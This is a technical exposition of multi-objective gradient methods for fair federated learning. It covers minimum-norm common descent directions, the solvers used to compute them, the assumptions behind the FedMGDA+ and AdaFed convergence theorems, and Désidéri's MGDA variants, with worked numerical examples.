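Every client's loss falls by at least ½η‖d‖² in every round. The total decrease over T rounds cannot exceed the gap between the client's starting loss and its lowest possible value, so the length of the shortest d seen so far shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Ordinary gradient descent on a single loss has the same rate, and an example by Cartis, Gould and Toint shows that it can do essentially no better in the worst case. Fliege and colleagues prove the same rate for a version that doesn't require L, because it halves the step until every loss has fallen far enough. For convex losses they obtain a rate of 1/T, and for strongly convex ones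 the error shrinks geometrically, as in ordinary gradient descent. The 1/T result bounds a weighted sum of the losses whose weights are determined only during the run, and both the convex and strongly convex results assume that the models converge. *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* extends the theory to losses whose curvature can grow with the length of the gradient.

The bound on the total decrease holds for each client separately, so the client whose loss can fall the least sets the tightest limit. If one client's loss can fall by only 0.01, the sum of η‖d‖² over the whole run cannot exceed 0.02, even if the model performs badly for every other client. The other clients' losses can fall faster only while those clients have zero weight.

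Hu, Ho and Yu prove the 1/√T convergence rate for any direction that lies in the convex hull of the client gradients and has no negative inner product with any of them, so convergence alone is not a reason to solve the quadratic program. Along such a direction d, the sum of all the losses falls at the rate g_1 · d + … + g_K · d. This rate is at least ‖d‖², the weighted average of the same terms, because no term is negative and no weight exceeds one. Only the minimum-norm direction, however, gives the least-helped client the largest possible gain per unit of distance.

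### Two clients

With two clients the program has one unknown, the weight λ of client 1, and Sener and Koltun give its solution:

λ = (g_2 − g_1) · g_2 / ‖g_1 − g_2‖², clipped to the interval from 0 to 1.

Clipping replaces a negative value with 0 and a value above 1 with 1. The value exceeds 1 when g_1 · g_2 > ‖g_1‖². A step in the direction −g_1 then lowers client 2's loss faster than client 1's, so client 2 needs no weight and d = g_1.

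For example, let g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−2, 2). The plain average is (−0.5, 1). Its inner product with g_1 is −0.5 and with g_2 it is 3, so a step of size η raises client 1's loss by about 0.5η while lowering client 2's by about 3η. The formula gives

λ = (−3, 2) · (−2, 2) / ‖(3, −2)‖² = 10/13.

Client 2 gets the remaining 3/13, and

d = (10/13)(1, 0) + (3/13)(−2, 2) = (4/13, 6/13).

Both inner products are now 4/13, which is also ‖d‖². Both losses fall by about 0.31η.

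Because of this protection, the average of the two losses falls about a quarter as fast as under plain averaging at the same step size. This is partly because d is shorter. For steps of equal length, the average loss falls half as fast.

### Why short gradients steer the update

Every client gradient is in the convex hull, so d is never longer than the shortest of them. When the gradients are perpendicular, each weight is proportional to 1/‖g_k‖². If two perpendicular gradients have lengths 1 and 10, the weights are 100/101 and 1/101, and d lies less than 6° from the short gradient. It lies so close because the method is designed to help the least-helped client as much as possible. Per unit of distance, a client's loss can fall no faster than ‖g_k‖, so a client with a short gradient will be the least helped unless the server moves almost straight along its gradient.

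Mohajer Hamidi and Yang object that clients near their own optimum, whose gradients are short, come to control the direction as training proceeds. In the one-parameter example with losses t² and 4(1 − t)², client 1 controls it completely when t < 0, because both gradients have the same sign and client 1's is always shorter. MGDA is then simply gradient descent on client 1's loss, so training from there ends at t = 0. At t = −1, for example, client 2 has zero weight even though its loss is 16 and client 1's is 1.

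A client with a short gradient can still have a high loss, for example if its labels are unpredictable. The method also ignores how many clients or examples a gradient represents, because adding copies of a vector does not change the convex hull. If 99 clients had the gradient g_2 = (−2, 2) and one had g_1 = (1, 0), d would be the same as if one client had each gradient.

The server can counteract differences in length by dividing each g_k by a positive number s_k before solving the program. Among clients with positive weight, the scaled rates g_k · d / s_k are then equal, so the true losses fall at rates proportional to s_k. FedMGDA+ scales gradients to unit length, which means s_k = ‖g_k‖. With two clients, both weights become 1/2 and d bisects the angle between the gradients. For the pair (1, 0) and (−2, 2), the losses fall at these rates per unit of distance:

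| Direction | Client 1 | Client 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.45 | 2.68 | 1.12 |
| Minimum norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Minimum norm, unit-length gradients | 0.38 | 1.08 | 0.73 |

When all weights are positive, the unscaled method makes all the losses fall at the same rate, whereas scaling gradients to unit length makes each loss fall at a rate proportional to the length of its gradient. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang reject unit-length scaling because they attribute the equal rates to it. Dividing each gradient by its client's loss instead, s_k = f_k, makes the losses fall by equal percentages, which is closer to their goal of faster progress for clients with high losses. LibMTL, a software library for multi-task learning, leaves gradients unscaled by default but can scale them by length or by loss.

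Unit-length scaling also removes a client's incentive to understate its loss to gain influence. Without scaling, if client 2 in the example multiplies its loss by 0.1, its true rate of progress per unit of distance rises from 0.55 to 1.64, and client 1's falls to 0.16. However, scaling gives a full-length vector to a client that has almost finished learning, even if what remains of its gradient is mostly noise. No positive scaling changes which models are Pareto stationary, so in the one-parameter example, a run from the left with small steps still stops at or just beyond t = 0.

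Directly opposed gradients cause a different problem. They cancel, which leaves d close to zero. Hu, Ho and Yu tested this with ten clients on CIFAR-10 and an attacker who sent a noisy, reversed copy of one client's gradient. MGDA assigned the opposed pair weights near 1/2 each, and training made little progress. Capping every weight substantially raised accuracy under attack and gave similar accuracy without an attack. However, the capped direction often conflicted with some client's gradient, so capping removes the guarantee that every client gains.

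### Solving the quadratic program

With more than two clients, the server needs an algorithm to find the weights. Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe method, which improves the weights by repeatedly solving the two-vector problem. It starts from equal weights and computes M once. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute v = Mλ, whose entries are the rates g_k · d for the current d = Gλ.
2. Find the client j with the smallest entry, the one that d helps least.
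3. Move the weights towards that client, replacing λ by (1 − γ)λ + γe_j, where e_j puts all the weight on client j.

The step γ minimises the length of the new vector on the segment from d to g_j:

γ = (‖d‖² − v_j) / (‖d‖² − 2v_j + M_jj), clipped to the interval from 0 to 1.

The method stops when γ is nearly zero or it reaches an iteration limit. Stopping early need not harm any client, because d is already a common descent direction if the smallest entry of v is positive. Its squared distance from the exact answer is then at most ‖d‖² − v_j.

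If we add a third client with g_3 = (2, −1) to the example, equal weights give d = (1/3, 1/3), which leaves client 2's loss unchanged to first order. One Frank–Wolfe step, with γ = 1/37, gives d = (10/37, 14/37), which lowers the three clients' losses at rates of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.16. This d is still some way from the exact solution.

Wolfe's minimum-norm-point method, published in 1976, reaches the exact solution in finitely many steps, apart from rounding. *The Minimum Euclidean-Norm Point on a Convex Polytope* (2017) describes it in terms of the affine minimiser of a set of points, the shortest vector in their affine hull. For a set of clients, one linear solve finds the weights of this vector, some of which may be negative. A set is a "corral" if its points are affinely independent and all these weights are positive. The method starts with the shortest gradient and alternates between two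 operations:

- A major cycle looks for a client with g_k · d < ‖d‖² and adds it to the set. If there is none, d is the answer, by the inequality proved above.
- Minor cycles repair the set if its affine minimiser has weights that are not all positive. The method moves the current weights towards those of the affine minimiser until one reaches zero, removes that client and solves again.

In the three-client example, the method starts at g_1 and adds client 2, which gives d = (4/13, 6/13). Client 3's rate is then 2/13, below ‖d‖² = 4/13, so the method adds client 3 to the set. The affine minimiser of all three gradients has weights −2, 1 and 2, and client 1 drops out because its weight is negative. Clients 2 and 3 end with weights 11/25 and 14/25, which gives d = (0.24, 0.32). Their losses fall at a rate of 0.16 and client 1's at 0.24. Client 1 has the shortest gradient but gets no weight,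 because the direction that resolves the sharper conflict between the other two already reduces its loss fast enough. The method therefore tends to favour short gradients but does not always do so.

The method terminates because each major cycle makes the vector strictly shorter. *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method* (2026) explains that no corral can therefore occur twice, and that there are only finitely many corrals. Frank–Wolfe steps, by contrast, only multiply an unwanted client's weight by 1 − γ, so the weight approaches zero but doesn't reach it unless γ = 1.

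Sener and Koltun decided against solvers from computational geometry because those were designed for many points in two or three dimensions, whereas training a deep network involves a few gradients with millions of entries. This does not rule out Wolfe's method, which can work entirely from the inner products in M.

A third option is to pass M and the constraints to a generic quadratic-programming solver. Active-set solvers start from an initial set of zero weights and revise it, much as Wolfe's method does, while interior-point solvers keep all the weights positive and approach the boundary gradually. Generic solvers also accept extra linear constraints, such as a cap on each weight or FedMGDA+'s limit on how far the weights may differ from preset values.

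## How much of the guarantee survives in real federated training?

The minimum-norm method lowers every client's loss if the server has every client's exact gradient and takes a short enough step. In federated training, most clients are absent from each round, and the rest send the result of many noisy local steps. Hu and colleagues nevertheless promise that FedMGDA+, their federated version of the method, does not sacrifice any participating client. They expect this to encourage clients to take part.

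### FedMGDA+ step by step

Each round has five steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients, by default a tenth of them, and sends them the current model w.
2. Each chosen client trains its copy on batches of its own data and returns its pseudo-gradient v_k = w − w_k.
3. The server scales each pseudo-gradient to unit length, u_k = v_k / ‖v_k‖.
4. The server finds the weights that minimise ‖Σ λ_k u_k‖² over the chosen clients. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, and each must lie within ε of a preset value.
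5. The server sets d = Σ λ_k u_k and moves the model to w − η_t d, where the step size η_t usually shrinks during training.

Setting ε = 0 fixes the weights at their preset values, λ_0, as in FedAvg, although the server still averages unit vectors. Setting ε = 1 leaves the weights free. Hu and colleagues wanted intermediate values partly to protect against malicious clients, as described earlier, and partly because preset weights can give better average performance.

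### What the convergence theorems assume

Both theorems for FedMGDA+ apply when each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, so that v_k is a multiple of the client gradient. The first allows non-convex losses. Suppose that every client gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved and is never longer than C, and that η_t ≤ 1/(2L). Let d_t be the minimum-norm direction for all K clients in round t, and let σ_t be the root-mean-square distance between d_t and the direction that the server computes from the sampled clients. Then, for every client k,

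min over t ≤ T of E‖d_t‖² ≤ 2 [ f_k(w_0) − E f_k(w_(T+1)) + Σ η_t (Cσ_t + Lη_t σ_t²) ] / Σ η_t.

The right-hand side goes to zero if at least one client's loss is bounded below, the step sizes η_t sum to infinity, and the products η_t σ_t have a finite sum.

The last two conditions can both hold only if the sampling error σ_t falls towards zero. If σ_t always exceeded some positive number c, the sum of the products η_tσ_t would be at least c times the sum of the η_t, which is infinite. Nothing in the algorithm makes σ_t shrink. In the one-parameter example with losses t² and 4(1 − t)², a server that samples one of the two clients at random has a σ_t of at least 1.37 everywhere between t = 0 and t = 1. The error does fall to zero if one model fits every client perfectly, because all the gradients then vanish, but such clients have no lasting conflict. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang impose the same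 condition on AdaFed with noisy gradients and call it easy to satisfy. With η_t proportional to 1/t, they need σ_t to fall only as fast as some small power of 1/t, but with a fixed batch size it may not fall at all.

The second theorem requires convex losses with bounded gradients. Every round must also include a client whose loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, and whose weight stays above a positive constant. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the expected squared distance from the model to the nearest Pareto-stationary model shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The model can still move around within the Pareto-stationary set. If the server samples one client per round in the one-parameter example, the model reaches the interval from 0 to 1 and then moves towards the optimum of whichever client is sampled each round.

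The proof has a gap because it assumes that no client's loss is higher at the nearest Pareto-stationary model than at the current one. If two clients have losses f_1 = x² + 9y² and f_2 = (x − 1)² + 9(y − 1)², the Pareto-stationary models form the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the one nearest to (0.6, 0.4) is (0.5, 0.5). Moving there raises client 1's loss from 1.8 to 2.5. The theorem may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

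### How the bound on the weights can hurt a client

The proof of the first theorem also leaves out the bound ε, which can break the promise even with exact gradients and every client present. Suppose three clients have the unit updates (1, 0), (−0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), with preset weights of 1/3 each. If client 1 has weight λ, then

u_1 · d = λ − 0.707(1 − λ),

which is negative when λ is below 0.414. Client 1 is therefore hurt unless ε is at least about 0.081.

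| ε | Weight of client 1 | u_1 · d | u_2 · d and u_3 · d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.138 | 0.431 |
| 0.05 | 0.383 | −0.053 | 0.346 |
| 0.081 | 0.414 | 0.000 | 0.293 |
| 0.167 or more | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.146 |

A larger majority makes the problem worse. With nine copies of the second update instead of two, client 1 still needs a weight of 0.414, but its preset weight is now 0.1, so ε must be at least 0.314.

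A loose enough bound does no harm. Because all the updates have unit length, the minimum-norm solution never needs to give any client a weight above 1/2. The solution can be written as d = λ_k u_k + (1 − λ_k)h, where h is a weighted average of the other updates and so is no longer than u_k. The shortest vector on the segment between u_k and h therefore cannot lie nearer to u_k than to h, which means λ_k ≤ 1/2. Setting ε = 0.5 changes nothing unless some preset weight exceeds 1/2. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang tried values from 0.01 to 1 for FedMGDA+ on CIFAR-10, with ten clients in each round, and 0.5 worked best, so the setting they chose was probably equivalent to having no bound.

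A tight bound also changes where training ends. If we add a copy of the second client to the one-parameter example and give each client a preset weight of 1/3, the unit updates between t = 0 and t = 1 are 1, −1 and −1. Any ε below 1/6 leaves client 1 with less than half the weight, so the model moves all the way to t = 1, the worst Pareto-optimal model for client 1. Plain averaging would stop at t = 0.89 because client 1's gradient grows longer as the others' shrink, a change that unit-length scaling removes.

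### Absent clients and stalled models

A common descent direction for the sampled clients can raise the loss of clients that weren't sampled. If the server samples 10 of 100 clients, the guarantee doesn't cover a given client in nine rounds out of ten on average. When client 1 in the three-client example is absent, the server moves along the update direction the other two clients share, and client 1's loss rises at a rate of 0.71 per unit of distance (taking its gradient to have length 1). Moving along the average of all three unit updates would raise it at a rate of only 0.28. Unlike some other methods, FedMGDA+ doesn't store updates from absent clients.

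Hu and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in sampling, because with the full set of clients the method can stop when some non-negative weights make the gradients cancel. With more clients than parameters, the gradients are linearly dependent, so some combination of them always cancels, but it may need negative weights. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that the method stops after a single iteration. With one parameter and gradients of 1 and 2, for example, the minimum-norm direction is 1, so the method continues. But a halt does become likely as the number of clients grows, because their gradients then tend to surround the origin. With one parameter, two gradients of opposite sign are enough. For gradients that point in independent random directions, a classical formula due to Wendel gives an even chance of a halt when there are twice as many clients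 as parameters. Small models shared by many phones could face this problem, but networks with millions of parameters are very unlikely to.

A halted model is Pareto stationary, even if every client's loss is high. Sampling gets it moving again, but the weighted sum of all K rates g_k · d is zero at such a model, so if the sampled clients gain and any of them has a positive weight, some absent client must lose.

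### When the server's vectors are not gradients

Local training and small batches weaken the guarantee in the same way, because the server solves the quadratic program for vectors v_k that differ from the client gradients. Let e_k = ‖v_k − g_k‖, after rescaling v_k to allow for the number and size of the local steps. If the weights are otherwise free, v_k · d ≥ ‖d‖², and so

g_k · d ≥ ‖d‖² − e_k‖d‖ = ‖d‖(‖d‖ − e_k).

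The guarantee holds for client k as long as the client's error is shorter than d. As the model approaches Pareto stationarity, d shrinks to zero but the errors may not, so the guarantee can fail.

The margin also narrows with more clients. The minimum-norm direction of K perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√K, which is 0.22 for twenty clients. Gwardys and colleagues measured a first-round cosine of 0.85 with twenty clients, which for unit vectors corresponds to an error of 0.55, well above the margin. A client with such an error does not necessarily lose, since much of the error may be perpendicular to d, but the inequality no longer rules out a loss.

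Each further local step adds to the error. With τ local steps of size η on all of a client's data, the average of its local gradients differs from g_k by at most ½(τ − 1)ηLC. A small example shows what happens when this error is large. The model stands at (3, 1), and the clients have the losses

f_1 = ½(x² + 9y²) and f_2 = ½((x − 3)² + (y − 3)²).

If both clients train all the way to their own minima, their pseudo-gradients are (3, 1) and (0, −2). The minimum-norm direction is (1, −1), which has an inner product of 2 with both. But client 1's true gradient is (3, 9), and its inner product with that direction is −6, so client 1's loss rises however short the server's step is. Scaling the pseudo-gradients to unit length does not prevent this.

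Hu and colleagues have no theorem for FedMGDA+ with several local steps, but they expect it to optimise some proxy problem. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang prove that AdaFed converges with several local steps, but they assume that the weights computed from pseudo-gradients approach those computed from gradients, which is much of what one would want to establish.

Noise from small batches can also bias the update direction, even if every gradient estimate is unbiased, because minimum-norm weights depend non-linearly on the gradients. With fixed weights, unbiased estimates give an unbiased average, so the errors tend to cancel over many rounds. Suppose client 1's gradient is (1, 0), with no noise, and client 2's is (0, 1), but client 2's batches yield (0, 2) or (0, 0) with equal probability. Without noise, the direction would be (0.5, 0.5). With noise, the server computes (0.8, 0.4) half the time and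 (0, 0) the other half, which averages to (0.4, 0.2). Client 2 then progresses half as fast as client 1 only because its estimates are noisy.

Unit-length scaling can introduce its own bias. For example, the estimates (1, 1) and (−1, 1) average to the true gradient (0, 1), but after each is scaled to unit length, they average to about (0, 0.71). According to earlier analyses by Liu and Vicente and by Zhou and co-authors, which Yang and colleagues cite, a biased direction can make training diverge.

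### Steps that are too long

Even an exact common descent direction is guaranteed to lower every client's loss only if the step is small enough. If the gradients are not scaled, the smoothness bound from the previous section ensures that every loss falls when η is below 2/L and d is not zero. If they are scaled to unit length, the same argument requires η to be below 2‖g_k‖/L for every client. The limit then depends on the client with the smallest gradient, and it goes to zero as that client approaches its own optimum.

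In the one-parameter example at t = −0.01, both unit gradients are −1. A step of size 0.1 takes the model to t = 0.09 and raises client 1's loss from 0.0001 to 0.0081. Without scaling, the same step size would move the model only to t = −0.008, because the direction is as short as client 1's gradient. AdaFed similarly requires a step size of at most 2/L times the smallest f_k^γ, so the limit depends on the client with the lowest loss. Here γ controls how strongly the method favours clients with high losses.

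L is unknown in practice, so the step size is tuned by trial. Hu and colleagues tried initial values from 0.5 to 2 with several amounts of decay. In their CIFAR-10 runs with full batches and a fifth of the clients in each round, training with an initial value of 1 and no decay collapsed to a mean accuracy of 6.5%, compared with 70% with a suitable decay.

### Convergence rates for tasks averaged over clients

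Later theory deals with local steps and noise, but mostly for a related problem. In FMGDA and FSMGDA, the two algorithms of Yang and colleagues, each objective is a task averaged over clients. The server averages the clients' updates for each task and then solves the minimum-norm problem over the tasks, so the guarantees do not generally extend to individual clients. The theorems cover one separate objective per client as a special case, provided that every client takes part in every round.

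FMGDA uses full local gradients. Let S be the number of tasks, τ the number of local steps, η_L the local step size, η the server's step size and G a bound on the length of the gradients. For non-convex losses, the squared length of the direction in the best of T rounds is at most

16(f_s(w_0) − f_s^min)/(ηT) + 16η_L²τ²L²G²(1 + S²)/η,

where f_s is the loss on any task s that has a lower limit f_s^min. The first term has the same 1/T rate as gradient descent on a single loss. The second is the price of local training, and more rounds do not reduce it unless the local steps become smaller. Yang and colleagues make η_L proportional to 1/√T, which restores the 1/T rate. The local gradients are then nearly identical, so a client's extra steps mostly repeat what the first one found. With 100 clients as separate objectives, the factor 1 + S² is 10,001, and the local steps must be very small indeed.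 For strongly convex losses, FMGDA converges exponentially fast under a similar restriction.

FSMGDA uses gradients from random samples of the data. To control the noise, Yang and colleagues assume that, for any two models x and y and independent samples ξ and ξ′,

E‖∇f(x, ξ) − ∇f(y, ξ′)‖² ≤ α‖x − y‖² + βσ².

When x = y, the left-hand side is twice the variance of the gradient estimate, so βσ² limits the noise. The bound contains the term (2S² + 4)βσ², which does not shrink with longer training. FSMGDA's published rate of 1/√T for non-convex losses therefore requires β to shrink in proportion to the step size, which is proportional to 1/√T. A client could achieve this by doubling its batch size whenever the planned number of rounds quadruples. With a fixed batch size, the theorem guarantees only that the direction shrinks to a level set by the noise.

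Zhao, You and colleagues (2026), in *A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization*, remove the need for shrinking noise by correcting each gradient estimate. For each task, a client at local model x draws a sample ξ and computes

∇F(x, ξ) + (1 − a)(g_prev − ∇F(w_prev, ξ)),

where w_prev is the previous shared model, g_prev is the server's previous gradient estimate for the task, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The client evaluates the same sample at both models. If the models are close, most of the sampling noise cancels, and the new estimate keeps the accuracy built up in earlier rounds. The weights still depend non-linearly on the estimates, but as the estimates improve, the bias shrinks too.

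This correction improves the rate for the expected squared length from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, reaching a squared length of 0.01 takes 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000. Each local step now needs two gradients, and every client uploads one vector per task. Zhao and colleagues assume that all clients take part in every round and that their gradients stay bounded during the run. Their objectives are also tasks averaged over all clients, so the faster rate does not show that any individual client is protected.

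### How many clients improved in each round

Hu and colleagues also tested their guarantee directly. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, none with more than five of the ten classes, and measured the share of participants whose training loss didn't rise in each round. FedMGDA+ consistently had a higher share than the other methods. Its share stayed below 100% with batches of 10 images but approached 100% with full batches and a shrinking step size. Hu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise in the small batches. However, each client made one pass through 400 training images, so switching to full batches also cut the local steps from 40 to 1, and the comparison can't separate noise from the error that local training adds.

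Mohajer Hamidi and Yang also measured the share of participating clients that improved, using batches of 64. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round, and on CIFAR-100 with ten clients that all took part in every round. AdaFed and FedMGDA+ consistently improved a larger share of clients than the other fair methods, and after enough rounds the share for both approached 100%, with some fluctuation. Small batches and more than one local step therefore did not prevent nearly all participants from improving late in training. By then the network may have fitted much of the training data, which would leave less conflict between clients.

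A tiny improvement counts as much as a large one in this measure, and a server that never changed the model would score 100%. The measure also excludes the 90 clients absent from each round in Mohajer Hamidi and Yang's CIFAR-10 runs, and the update direction does not protect those clients from higher losses.

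## How can a common descent direction be computed without a quadratic program?

The minimum-norm method needs a quadratic program because its weights cannot be negative. The solver must determine which clients get zero weight before it can solve linear equations for the rest. The server can avoid this search by fixing in advance the ratio at which the clients' losses should fall. The conditions on d are then equations, so d can be computed with a formula. Alternatively, instead of solving the program, the server can improve the weights each round with a single step that takes little computation.

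### AdaFed's two phases

Mohajer Hamidi and Yang designed AdaFed to meet two conditions: every participating client's loss must fall, and larger losses must fall faster. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang satisfy both by making the rates proportional to a power of the losses:

g_k · d = r_k ‖d‖², where r_k = |f_k|^γ and γ > 0.

With γ = 1, all losses fall by the same percentage. With γ = 2, if one client's loss is twice another's, the larger loss falls four times as fast.

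Besides its pseudo-gradient, each participating client uploads one extra number, its latest loss. (Using the loss accumulated over the local steps instead made no overall difference in the experiments.)

In the first phase, the server replaces g_1, …, g_K with perpendicular vectors z_1, …, z_K that span the same space. The Gram–Schmidt process, the standard way to do this, subtracts from each vector its projections onto the earlier ones. AdaFed also divides by a number A_k that controls the rates:

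z_1 = g_1 / r_1,

z_k = (g_k − b_k1 z_1 − … − b_k,k−1 z_(k−1)) / A_k, with A_k = r_k − b_k1 − … − b_k,k−1,

where b_ki = g_k · z_i / ‖z_i‖².

In the second phase, the server finds the shortest vector in the convex hull of the z_k. Because they are perpendicular, ‖Σ λ_k z_k‖² is just Σ λ_k² ‖z_k‖². If the weights only have to sum to one, the minimum makes λ_k ‖z_k‖² the same for every client, which gives

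λ_k = (1/‖z_k‖²) / (1/‖z_1‖² + … + 1/‖z_K‖²).

These weights are all positive, so the server doesn't have to enforce the nonnegativity constraint that makes the quadratic program hard. The direction is d = λ_1 z_1 + … + λ_K z_K.

To see why the losses fall at the intended rates, let c be the common value of λ_k ‖z_k‖². The z_k are perpendicular, so z_k · d = c for every k. Rearranging the recursion gives

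g_k = A_k z_k + b_k1 z_1 + … + b_k,k−1 z_(k−1).

A_k was chosen so that the coefficients on the right add up to r_k. Taking the inner product with d therefore gives g_k · d = r_k c. Since ‖d‖² is the weighted average of the z_k · d, it also equals c.

Take the gradients from the earlier example, g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−2, 2), with losses of 1 and 4 and γ = 1. Then z_1 = (1, 0), b_21 = −2 and A_2 = 4 + 2 = 6, so z_2 = (0, 2)/6 = (0, 1/3). The weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and d = (0.1, 0.3). The inner products are g_1 · d = 0.1 and g_2 · d = 0.4, in the same ratio as the losses. Other values of γ give these rates per unit of distance:

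| γ | Client 1 | Client 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (here the minimum-norm direction) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.77 | 0.94 |

As γ grows, the direction approaches (0, 1), along which client 1's loss does not change. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang leave γ to be tuned. They also point out that a client could join midway through training, since its high loss would fall faster than the others' for a few rounds.

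As in AFL and q-FFL, a client can gain by overstating its loss. With γ = 1, if client 1 adds 3 to its reported loss, its rate rises from 0.32 to 0.55 and client 2's drops from 1.26 to 0.55.

### How long the step can be

For AdaFed's direction, the earlier smoothness bound, in which L limits how quickly the client gradients change, becomes

f_k(w − ηd) ≤ f_k(w) − η r_k ‖d‖² + ½Lη² ‖d‖².

Client k's loss cannot rise as long as η ≤ 2r_k/L. Requiring this for every client gives Mohajer Hamidi and Yang's step-size condition. This limit shrinks as the losses approach zero, and d does not always shorten enough to compensate. With a single client, d = g/|f|^γ. If its loss is ½x², the length of d is proportional to |x|^(1−2γ), so for γ above ½, d gets longer as the model approaches the optimum. A fixed step size that worked early in training will then overshoot.

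### The same direction from one linear solve

Mohajer Hamidi and Yang compute d by recursion, but a shorter formula follows from their results. The direction is a combination of the client gradients, so write d = Ga for some vector a of K numbers. The conditions g_k · d = c r_k for all clients then read

Ma = c r,

where r is the vector of the r_k. If the client gradients are linearly independent, M has an inverse and a = c M⁻¹r. Since ‖d‖² = aᵀMa = c² rᵀM⁻¹r must equal c, the constant is c = 1/(rᵀM⁻¹r), and

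d = G M⁻¹r / (rᵀM⁻¹r).

Only one vector in the span of the gradients has the required inner products with all of them, so this is AdaFed's direction. The server can compute it by solving one K × K linear system.

In the example, M has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 8). Solving the system gives M⁻¹r = (4, 1.5) and rᵀM⁻¹r = 10, so d = 0.4 g_1 + 0.15 g_2 = (0.1, 0.3), as before. The weights on the original gradients can be negative, which the quadratic program does not allow, so the two methods may lead to different models.

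The formula treats all clients alike. Renumbering them changes the vectors z_k but not d.

The recursion can also fail where the linear solve works. For example, if γ = 0, g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (1, 1), then r = (1, 1), z_1 = (1, 0) and b_21 = 1, so A_2 = 1 − 1 = 0 and the recursion divides by zero. The linear solve gives M⁻¹r = (1, 0) and d = (1, 0), along which both losses fall at a rate of 1. The divisor is zero because client 1's gradient alone already gives client 2 exactly its required rate. Processing client 2 first avoids the zero and gives the same d. AdaFed requires γ > 0, but these gradients cause the same failure at any γ if the two losses are equal.

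A_k is unlikely to be exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic, and a value near zero usually does little harm. It makes z_k very long, but the weight λ_k shrinks faster than z_k grows.

Both versions fail when the gradients are linearly dependent. If g_2 = 2g_1, for instance, client 2's loss changes twice as fast as client 1's in every direction, so no common descent direction can make the rates equal. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang consider independence a reasonable assumption because deep networks have far more parameters than there are clients in a round, and they report that their experiments support it.

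Even when the gradients are linearly independent, enforcing the fixed ratio can greatly slow progress. Let g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (1, 0.1), with client 2's loss twice client 1's and γ = 1. The formula gives d ≈ (0.01, 0.10), which is almost perpendicular to both gradients. Per unit of distance, the losses fall at rates of 0.10 and 0.20, whereas using g_1 as the direction would lower both at a rate of 1. The exact two-to-one ratio therefore slows client 1's progress tenfold and client 2's fivefold, even though their gradients are nearly the same. This could happen when clients have similar data but different losses.

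### Désidéri's direct method

AdaFed's two phases match the method now called MGDA II, which Désidéri published in a 2012 INRIA report. Giacomini (2013), in a thesis that Désidéri co-supervised, gives the same recursion and weights, with a freely chosen positive scale factor S_k in place of r_k. Setting S_k = |f_k|^γ yields AdaFed. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang add this choice of scale, the federated algorithm around it and the convergence proofs.

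The older method handles a zero divisor by replacing A_k with εS_k for some small ε. In the example above, client 2's loss then falls 1 + ε times as fast as client 1's instead of equally fast. Giacomini also called the effect of the order of the gradients an open question. The linear-solve formula shows that, for independent gradients, the order has no effect apart from rounding and this replacement.

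Fiorini and colleagues' two main objections to MGDA II are that its scale factors matter a great deal but are arbitrary, and that it requires independent gradients. AdaFed offers a rule for the scale factors but still requires independence. Giacomini warns of instability when a divisor changes sign or the gradients are strongly correlated, and considers the original minimum-norm method more reliable in those cases.

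Désidéri kept revising the method. According to *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification*, tests that showed the importance of scaling led to a modified normalisation, MGDA-IIb. The next version, MGDA III, deals with dependence by using as few gradients as possible:

1. Start from the gradient g_i for which the smallest value of g_j · g_i / ‖g_i‖², over all j, is largest. It is the best single direction for the client it helps least, relative to its own client.
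2. Compute d from the gradients chosen so far, and check whether every remaining loss would fall at a rate of at least a‖d‖², for a threshold a between 0 and 1. If so, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the gradient that d helps least, make it perpendicular to the others and repeat the check.

If the new gradient is a linear combination of those already chosen, its perpendicular part is zero, and the method checks the signs of the combination's coefficients. If none is positive, the gradients cancel with non-negative weights, so the model is Pareto stationary. If any is positive, the test is inconclusive, and Désidéri returned to the original minimum-norm problem.

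Fiorini and colleagues found that this happens in simple cases. A high threshold can be enough to cause it. With gradients (5, 2), (0, 5) and (−5, 2), a step against the second gradient alone lowers the first and third losses at 0.4 times the rate at which it lowers the second. A threshold of 0.5 rejects this direction even though it lowers all three losses, and the method continues until it reaches an inconclusive test. Fiorini and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold to zero.

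This didn't work in every case. With gradients (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (−1, 0.1), the method starts from client 2 and adds client 3, but the resulting direction raises client 1's loss. Client 1's gradient is then linearly dependent on the other two, because all three lie in a plane. Wolfe's method would drop client 2 and continue with clients 1 and 3, but MGDA III can't remove gradients. Fiorini and colleagues instead double the gradient of any client whose loss would rise, then restart. In this example, the second attempt starts from client 1, adds client 3 and reaches d = (0.002, 0.067), which lowers all three losses. They also tried starting from the most isolated gradient, which made restarts rarer, but they have no proof that either change always avoids the problem.

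### Setting the rates from curvature

AdaFed's r_k depends only on the size of the loss. Hamidi and Ye (2025), in *Distributed Quasi-Newton Method for Fair and Fast Federated Learning*, use curvature instead. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which lengthens the step where the loss is flat and shortens it where the loss curves sharply. Quasi-Newton methods estimate that inverse from successive gradients. If B_k is client k's estimate, the client's loss would fall along its own quasi-Newton direction at the rate g_k · B_k g_k.

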